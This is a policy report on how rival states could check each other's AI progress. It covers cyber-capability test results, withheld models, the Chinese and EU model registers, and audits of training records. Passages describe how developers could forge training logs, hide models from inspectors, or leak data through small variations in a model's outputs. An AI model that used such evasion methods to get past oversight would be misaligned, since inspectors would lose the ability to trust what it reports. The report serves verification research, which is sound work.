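A lag measured in months can make a large gap in ability look small when the leading models are improving quickly. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, with a lag of only four months. But on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. AISI says its estimate cannot predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

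The lag is still useful to a government preparing its defences, because it gives a rough idea of how long hospitals and power companies have before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking abilities and no safeguards. But a state checking an agreement needs to know what its rival's developers can do now, including with models they have not published.

### What developers keep back

A published model shows the minimum that a country's developers can do. If an agreement banned models above a certain capability and a company published one, any other party could download it and prove the violation. But a weak published model would not show that the country was complying, because its developers could have a stronger, unreleased one.

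OpenAI's perplexity figures included an unreleased model stronger than its public ones. Chinese developers also release models some time after building them, and sometimes don't release everything they build. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot put the model online on 23 October 2026 but planned to release the weights only on 4 November. Until then, foreign testers could reach it only through Moonshot's own service.

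The downloadable version also differed from the original. *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by, reports that further training had made the model much better at finding security flaws. Moonshot therefore removed cybersecurity data from both stages of training for the open-weight version. On the company's own test, which uses recently discovered flaws in Linux and other software, the original solved 90.5% of the tasks and the open-weight version 81.0%. An agency that tested the download would have put the model's failure rate at 19%, twice the original's 9.5%. It would still have noticed the big improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%.

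Moonshot disclosed the difference and seems to have been trying to prevent misuse, not to deceive anyone. But a state that wanted to hide its progress could do the same without disclosing it. Commercial pressure limits how much it could hold back. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that Chinese companies have given up revenue by publishing their weights but have gained trust and users around the world. A company that published only old models would lose those users to competitors. That pressure would largely disappear if a government ordered every company to hold back at once.

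Beijing has taken a step towards having that power. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on the industry to encourage open source but also warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the criteria. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 FLOP to train or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The draft would ban exporting AI that is very good at writing malicious code, evading security systems or copying itself, unless it was already public.

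These are some of the abilities that CAISI and AISI most want to measure. If the draft became law and officials applied it strictly, foreign agencies could still download ordinary Chinese models but not the ones that worried them most. The agencies might be able to use those restricted models online. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews, cites an account linked to Chinese state television as saying that the controls would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

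The effect may be much milder. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports of open-source AI would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences, and Colville thinks it is unclear whether the rules will amount to more than paperwork. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). But since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including when they license a model's weights for use abroad. The Chinese government therefore already learns about these releases in advance, though it does not yet decide whether to allow them.

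### What a Chinese agency could test

China would find it harder to test American models in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own or their partners' servers. Outsiders must send questions through an interface that the company controls. AISI points out that this lets a developer monitor users, block dangerous requests, ban accounts and withdraw a model. These are sensible precautions against criminals, but they would also let a company see a foreign government's test questions and end the test at any time.

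A Chinese agency would also test a more restricted product than CAISI did. OpenAI and Anthropic add system-level safeguards to their models, such as filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do, but the public versions have them switched on. If a filter blocks a task, the tester sees a failure, so the public versions would look weakest in cyber and biology, where a rival would most want accurate results.

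UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of the way the model was hosted. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before it had published the weights. The agencies had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

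The testers still learned a good deal about Kimi K3's abilities. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2, but never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that the model can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without human help.

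Moonshot later published the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so the agencies could run the tests they had missed. A Chinese agency that missed tests on GPT-5.5 could not run them later in this way.

American companies also have a commercial reason to be wary of anyone who asks their models many difficult questions, because a competitor could use the answers for distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against this in October 2026, and that American developers now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning. Distillation is widely thought to have helped Chinese developers catch up, though several leading ones deny it. To the company, a thorough capability evaluation looks much like distillation, because a single customer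 sends thousands of hard problems and records every answer. Defences against distillation could therefore also shut out a foreign testing agency, even if nobody intended that.

### Whether other countries would believe the results

CAISI's results would be more useful in a dispute between states if the agency had no stake in the outcome. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as a comparison of American and "adversary AI", said the results made clear that "American AI dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted the phrase "adversary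 AI" in the second paragraph of *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

In the first evaluation, CAISI measured capability and also counted how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. That count may matter to American buyers, but a Chinese official could easily use it to dismiss the whole report as propaganda.

Western sources have raised doubts too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the American lead growing, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a private company that tests models, shows it holding roughly steady. But private indexes can shift too. In October, kv.by reported a score of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on that index, three points behind the leader. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported 47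 for the same model and 65 for the leader, by then a newer model. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, which caused some of the apparent decline.

CAISI's estimates are not unusual in size. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla of three to six months, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine. An earlier British review, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, used other organisations' data and put the gap at four to eight months. CAISI has also published findings favourable to Chinese companies, such as that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI, using its own tasks, agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber as Opus 4.6. Chinese officials may not find that agreement very reassuring, since Britain is an American ally and the two agencies sometimes test models together.

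A better reason to trust the results is that other countries can check some of them. A laboratory in Beijing or São Paulo could download GLM-5.2, run ExploitBench and see whether it also gets about 21%. It should not expect an exact match, because the joint assessment in July scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark, a bigger difference than the standard error of 0.9 points in CAISI's report would suggest.

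The laboratory could not check PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions private. It also could not repeat the American side of the comparison, which would require models with their safeguards switched off. In the Kimi K3 assessment, it would not know which models to ask for. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the agencies compared Kimi K3's 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for top American models that they did not name. Other countries can confirm roughly how capable the Chinese model is, but they have to rely on the American government's account of how far it is behind.

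## Model registers in China and the European Union

A government that cannot test a rival's model may still be able to look it up in a model register. China has run one since 2023, and the European Union has required developers to notify it of the largest models since August 2025. China mainly wanted to control what AI services tell its public, and the EU wanted to reduce risks in its own market, so neither set up its system to check on a rival.

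### How companies file in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, first required companies to register algorithms. Since March 2022, they have had to file the software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates content on their services, as the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The rule covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that could influence what people think or move them to act. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, a company must submit its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a report assessing the algorithm's safety and a text for publication within ten working days of starting such a service.

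Generative AI services that could influence or mobilise the public must also undergo a security assessment under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), according to the Library of Congress (2023). A draft would have made every company apply for one before offering a generative AI service to the public. The final measures count a company as a provider even if it only offers its model to other businesses through a programming interface.

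In China, a generative product needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call a "dual filing" requirement. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which forwards the application to Beijing. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register with the local office.

The security assessment has little to do with dangerous capabilities. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes the rules as aimed particularly at the safety of information content in public-facing services. Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and prevent banned output, including incitement to subversion or ethnic hatred. A national standard adds requirements for training data, such as procedures for keeping out personal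 information. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the stricter parts may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A rival could infer from a successful filing that officials were satisfied with how a service handles sensitive topics, but would learn almost nothing about whether the model could break into a power company's computers.

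### What outsiders can read

China's public list gives each model's name, the company that filed it, the company's location and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). The list had 64 entries in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). By the end of 2025 it had 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 1,245 services on 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps and functions that use filed models, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC added more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

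These totals are a poor measure of China's progress in AI. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that they don't equal the number of models or the number of companies. A firm can register several services, and a narrow customer-service assistant counts the same as DeepSeek's best model.

Individual entries are more useful. Companies must file before they launch, so an entry can give early notice of a product. In November 2026, Shanghai's regulator announced that Apple had registered its AI service for tablets and laptops, about a month before the planned launch in China (*Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator*, 2026). But the entry's name doesn't identify the models behind the service. Apple had trained its own model for China with help from the Chinese company Alibaba, and users will also be able to reach Alibaba's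 Qwen model through the service.

App makers must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. An analyst could collect these notices to see which models Chinese businesses rely on. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* recommends the filing data to foreign investors and officials who were surprised by DeepSeek's rise. The data can help them find companies worth watching, but they would still have to test the models to judge their quality.

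Chinese officials can learn much more than the list shows. Article 19 of the Measures requires a provider under inspection to explain the source and amount of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. The same article requires inspectors to keep state and trade secrets confidential.

### What the European Union asks

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. A Chinese company that files shortly before launch could inform its government months later than the EU rule would require. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether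 to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Act's Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used in training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
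- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users.

The criterion on evaluations is the most relevant to algorithmic progress. A developer that needs only 3×10^24 FLOP to match the best models would not automatically have to notify the Commission, but the Commission could still designate its model based on its capabilities if somebody noticed the model first.

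Developers must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. It covers the model's intended tasks, release date, size, training methods and the computing power used to train it. For models with systemic risk, it also describes the developer's tests and their results. Developers of these models must keep the documentation even if they publish the weights, as Arab48 notes in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

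The Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office starts by requesting information and can run its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. The Act lets the office appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. A company that gives a false or misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases the Commission can also restrict or recall a model, as its spokesman said in September after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents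 (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

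Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. The Commission can therefore ask American and Chinese developers questions that the US and Chinese governments would struggle to ask each other's companies. Its power depends on those companies wanting European customers, and it does not share what it learns. It has not named the companies it wrote to, and Cornelißen notes that it declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

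The table compares what a rival state could learn from the two systems. Developers publish some of the confidential facts themselves, especially release dates and favourable test scores.

| Fact | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Public to within about two months, from the CAC's notices | Release date in the documentation, confidential |
| Training computing | Missing from the public list | In the documentation, confidential |
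| Test results | Safety assessment, mostly about content, missing from the public list | Evaluation results for models with systemic risk, confidential |
| Intended use | Service name public, field of use included in the algorithm filing | Intended tasks in the documentation, confidential |
| Training data | Officials can demand an explanation | Developer must publish a summary |

### Other registers and proposals

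The export registration that China introduced in October 2026 is in effect a second register, run by its Ministry of Commerce. It covers licences for use abroad, sales of a technology's ownership, and companies that come under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this step in earlier revisions of the export list and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the process within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The draft export controls depend partly on a model's size and its place in world rankings, so this register could eventually hold better evidence of capability than the CAC's, though foreign governments would have no right to see it.

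New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large AI developers to register with the state. A list of developers would help an inspecting government decide which companies to watch, but the government would need more information to track their models.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a fuller register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They wanted governments to have basic facts about large models that only the developers then knew. States could turn national registers into an international one by exchanging entries. They already do something similar for satellites under a 1975 convention, reporting each object's launch date, basic orbit and general function to the United Nations.

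### An imagined entry

Suppose that two rivals agree to exchange such entries, and one of them receives this:

| Item | Declared |
|---|---|
| Model | Lantern 3, from a company in Shanghai |
| Training | 1 March to 30 May 2027, on 2,000 H100s at one named site |
| Training computing | 6×10^24 FLOP |
| Size and data | 200 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens |
| Test result | 40% on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises |
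| Intended use | Office assistant |

The inspecting state can first check whether the figures agree with each other. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, if the model uses all its parameters every time. For 200 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, that gives 6×10^24 operations, which matches the declared total. The hardware figures also agree if each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, because 2,000 chips could then perform about 6.2×10^24 operations in 90 days.

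If the entry is true, training the model used 60% of the computing that would trigger notification in the EU. It also occupied the site's chips for three months that spring, so they could not have trained a second model of similar size in that time. The inspecting state can therefore subtract those months from the time available for undeclared work there.

Suppose the developer lied about the data and trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The real total would be 1.8×10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. The developer would have needed about 5,800 chips to finish in 90 days, and the site would have drawn nearly 6 megawatts instead of 2. With 2,000 chips, training would have taken about 260 days and would have had to begin in September 2026. In either case, electricity records or an informant at the site could contradict the entry.

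Such evidence would not be conclusive, because the developer might have used the additional chips or months for other work. But it would have to say what that work was. If the developer had done the extra training at a site the inspecting state did not know about, the entry would still look consistent.

Some false statements are easier to detect. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the hacking test. A result of 60% would show that the declared 40% was too low, although the company might have tested its model badly rather than lied. The declared intended use is almost useless as evidence, since the same model can write office memos and search software for flaws.

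No outsider could do these calculations from China's public list, because the model's entry would give only a name, a company, a place and a number. In the EU, the Commission could obtain most of the figures if the model fell under its rules, but a rival government could not.

### Models that never reach a register

Companies, universities and research institutes don't have to file a generative AI model in China if they don't offer it to the public there, because Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's Measures exempts them. A state laboratory could therefore train a model of any size for its own use without entering it in the register.

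The AI Act leaves similar gaps. Under some conditions, it exempts models that companies use only for internal processes, and it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. These are among the models a rival would most want to know about, partly because a developer could use an internal model to speed up its research long before customers saw it.

China enforces its rules. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models, among other abuses of AI. In Shanghai, 15 large online platforms removed unregistered AI products and the advertisements and tutorials for them. But the campaign protected the government's control over domestic companies. If the government wanted to hide a model of its own, the same officials would decide whether anyone had to file it. European officials have more reason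 to press American and Chinese companies for honest answers, though they might be gentler with a military project in an EU member state.

### Why a false entry can still be useful

Every register relies on what developers declare, and a state that wanted to cheat could make false declarations. Even a false entry can still be useful, because it commits the state to a date, a site and a number of chips that later evidence from satellites, defectors or the model itself can show to be wrong. A state that has declared nothing can offer whatever explanation best fits the latest evidence against it.

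Nuclear inspectors have used declarations in this way. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors did not know how much was missing, but the discrepancy gave them good reason to ask for access to two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

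Inspectors can only contradict specific claims, so chip numbers and training dates are more useful in a register entry than a description such as "office assistant". A register is also more useful if it is supposed to be complete. If an agreement required an entry for every model above a certain level of computing or capability, including internal ones, evidence of a single unlisted model above that level would point to a violation. Today's Chinese rules allow a Beijing laboratory to have an unlisted model, so a foreign agency that discovered one would not have found a violation.

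## Auditing training records

An auditor can check the claims in a register entry against the records left by training the model. The developer has the training data, the code and copies of the half-trained model, which together determine almost exactly what the finished weights should be. An auditor who reruns part of the training should therefore get nearly the same result. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) designs an international inspection system around this idea. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests part of it on small language models. It defines a "proof of training data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a given set of weights.

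### From logs to a spot check

Rerunning all the training would be the surest test, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government would then need as much computing as all the developers it audited combined. The auditor would instead rerun short segments and use hashes to detect any later changes to the developer's records. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The audit has five steps.

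1. Before training, the developer fixes the data, the code and settings such as the size of the model, and gives the auditor hashes of them.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and hands over a hash of each copy.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some of the segments between one copy and the next at random.
4. The developer loads the real files for those segments onto a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The auditor checks that the files match the hashes.
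5. The computer starts from the first copy in each segment, trains it on the segment's data and compares the result with the next copy.

A careful forger might look for a second set of data that really would produce the same weights. Choi and colleagues make this much harder by preventing the developer from choosing the order of the data. The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to make a single seed. A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it must read the documents. If the developer later swaps one document for another, the formula gives a different order, and the saved copies of the model no longer match that order.

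### How many segments to check

Suppose the developer has forged a share f of the segments and the auditor recomputes m of them. The chance that one randomly chosen segment is genuine is 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one forgery is:

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. This assumes that recomputing a forged segment always exposes it.

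| Forged share | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 96% |

The same number of checks is enough for a run of any length, but the computing they take depends on the length. The imagined register entry for Lantern 3 listed 6×10^24 FLOP on 2,000 H100s over 90 days. If its developer saved 10,000 copies, one every 13 minutes, then recomputing 300 segments would take 3% of the original computing, or 60 H100s for 90 days. Shavit expects each copy to take up terabytes of storage, and 10,000 copies of 2 terabytes each would fill 20 petabytes. Saving fewer copies would reduce the storage, but each segment would then be longer and take more work to recompute.

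In this run, a forged share of 1% covers about 22 hours of work by 2,000 chips, or 6×10^22 FLOP. According to Scher, about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more than around 10^21 FLOP to develop, so the forged 1% could hide about sixty projects of that size. A forged share of 0.1% could hide six, and 300 checks would miss it about three times in four. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding a second large training run than at finding small research projects.

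### Why an honest repeat gives a different answer

Even if the developer has been truthful, the recomputed weights will not match exactly. Chips round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. An AI chip spreads its sums over thousands of small processors, and the order can vary from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so two runs of the same training gradually diverge.

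Recomputing in segments limits the drift, because each check starts again from a saved copy. The auditor then needs a tolerance for the remaining drift that is loose enough for honest developers to pass and tight enough to catch forgeries. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the recomputed weights and the declared ones, and divide it by the distance that the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. To decide how much error to accept, the auditor repeats honest training several times and measures how far apart the results are.

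In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that this random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating in the experiments so far. They are more cautious about repeating a run on a different type of chip, which can also change the results. An auditor may therefore need the same hardware as the developer. That would be awkward between rivals, since a Chinese auditor might need chips that American export controls keep out of China.

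*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how an auditor can rerun training on different hardware from the developer's. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs, rounds each result, and logs which way it rounded whenever the auditor's chip might round the other way. The auditor copies those choices so that differences never build up. It can then compare hashes of the weights instead of measuring the distance between them.

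Repeating calculations exactly is also becoming easier without such logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has published software that makes the calculations in its V4 model exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If other developers adopted similar methods, an auditor with the right chips could repeat the calculations and treat any mismatch as a reason for suspicion.

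### What the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens over 18,000 steps and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. They also examined three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because its makers had published the exact order of the training data.

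Their most useful finding was a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. A model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor can measure it for any document:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this document

If the declared records are true, memorisation of a document should peak in the first copy saved after the model trained on it. The team found this peak in GPT-2, and it was even clearer in the largest of the three Pythia models. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to see it, and the new tests together used about 1.3% as much computing as the training run.

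The researchers then forged training records. In one trial they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, which would let a developer hide the data used to train the finished model. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later copies showed no sign of having memorised the data supposedly used before it. The researchers tried to disguise such a jump by inventing copies halfway between the two ends, but these showed no sign of having memorised the data for their own segments.

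Secretly adding data was harder to detect. The memorisation test found nothing, because an auditor cannot look for documents it does not know about. But the researchers could see that the weights had moved unusually far in the affected segment, even when the extra material was only 5% computer code. Recomputing the segment also gave a result that did not match. They could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

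These checks are not proof, and the team acknowledges that small or well-disguised changes could go unnoticed. The method for fixing the data order also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training. An auditor could still recompute those segments but would have less protection against data invented to fit the weights. Developers now devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning, so the audit would be weakest for some of the most important recent work.

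### The pilots of 2026

The experiments did not address the political problem, because Choi and colleagues assumed that the auditor could see the data, code and weights and would keep them safe. Shavit's neutral computer would remove the need for this assumption, but both sides would have to be sure that it had no hidden way to leak information or fake results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such mutually trusted equipment "a tall order".

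Amodo is one of two organisations now working with real hardware. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. The rack recomputes work and compares the results using DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers despite small differences between machines. DiFR applies to running a finished model, so auditors may learn more from the pilot about checking how a model is used than how a developer trained it.

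Baker and colleagues estimate that the data from a single tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on where the tap sits in the cluster, so an auditor would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. Baker and colleagues write that confirming from those samples that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

The other pilot belongs to Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team, not Lucid, controls the test plan, and it publishes the results even when they are negative. This is better than a company testing its own product, because a rival state would not trust a method that only its inventors had tried to defeat. Amodo's article gives no results for either pilot, so neither yet shows whether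 rivals could rely on the technology.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for equipment that both sides trust, because each state suspects that the other might hide circuits in a chip, and nobody can reliably rule this out. In their design, each side uses chips it trusts and monitors what the other side's chips send. Optical splitters, which are pieces of glass fibre that divide a beam of light without electronics, copy data entering or leaving a data centre to the inspecting state's processor, which calculates hashes of it. Only the hashes go on to the inspecting state, and another splitter gives the developer a copy of them so it can check that nothing else is leaving with them.

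Later, the auditor can pick a hash and ask the developer to reproduce the data behind it in a separate, sealed facility. Optical splitters could control what goes in and out of that facility too, so the auditor could recompute work on the developer's own type of chip without trusting the chip.

The splitters cannot show what happens inside the data centre, because during training the chips exchange most of their data with one another and little of it crosses the boundary. The aim is to stop a developer from getting the results of secret work out of the building. Even that is difficult, because a developer could hide information in the small random variations of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token in the worst case. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough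 to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak.

The team has run a software simulation of part of the system but has not built the device. It expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months. The design also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

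### Proofs that keep the records secret

Cryptography might remove the need for a shared computer. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation produced the claimed result, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that it had trained a model on the data it committed to without revealing the data or the weights.

Proving the full training process currently takes far too much computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call such proofs "prohibitively expensive" for transformers. They cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months, and each step in training a large language model requires much more computation.

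Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove an easier claim, that a finished set of weights produced a reported score. After the developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test questions or text, and the developer runs the model and produces the proof. Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, while checking one took less than half a second. These times cover the main components of the calculation, which the team measured separately, and the test passages were only 512 tokens long. The largest model was also small by current standards, since China's draft export controls begin at 2 trillion parameters.

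The score can be perplexity, so a rival could pick the text and use this method to verify a figure like the ones OpenAI published. But the proof shows only how well a particular model performs, so it is a capability evaluation with better protection against lying. An auditor still needs the training records to learn which data and methods the developer used and how much computing the training took.

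### What the records say about efficiency

A surprisingly good test score can have several causes, and an audit could distinguish between them better than chip counts or further tests. An auditor can recompute a segment of the training run to measure how much computation each step takes, and read the code to see how the developer carried out those steps. If the training data includes many answers from another model, distillation becomes a likely explanation.

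An auditor with the code could measure the gain from an unfamiliar component by replacing it with an older one, as Gundlach and colleagues did. A test on a small model might understate the gain, since some innovations help more at larger scale, but it would be much stronger evidence than a surprising score.

A developer can still mislead the auditor with code that does unnecessary calculations. The auditor would reproduce the weights correctly but conclude that the method was less efficient than it really is. Baker and colleagues suggest that software could search the code for calculations that have no effect, though they expect this to be difficult.

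Rival states are unlikely to allow such a thorough examination, because the records contain what the developer wants to protect. The idea behind an efficiency gain may fit on a page, and Scher notes that small pieces of knowledge like this are hard to keep secret. A sealed room can stop an inspector from carrying out a large model's weights, which can fill terabytes, but the inspector could still remember a better way to train a model. If that method made training six times as efficient, the inspector's country could match the rival with a sixth of the chips it would otherwise need, so a state with few chips would gain the most from sending inspectors.

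Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this kind of openness could intensify competition by passing technology between rivals. They propose putting a tamper-proof processor next to each AI chip and having it report only general facts, for example that a run stayed below a certain number of FLOP. They think some version is feasible but say that several technical problems remain. Secure enclaves in existing chips offer a more limited form of the same protection.

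Some rules would let an auditor report a single number. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, to make the model less useful for AI research. An audit could confirm the percentage and disclose nothing else. A ban on new training methods is much harder to check this way, because somebody or something has to read the method to decide whether it is new.

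### Letting software read the code

Scher proposes using an AI system to screen a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations to human inspectors. For example, it might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without explaining how the algorithm works. He ranks this first among his twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Programmers already use similar tools, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, to find mistakes and security flaws, and he thinks some of these could be adapted.

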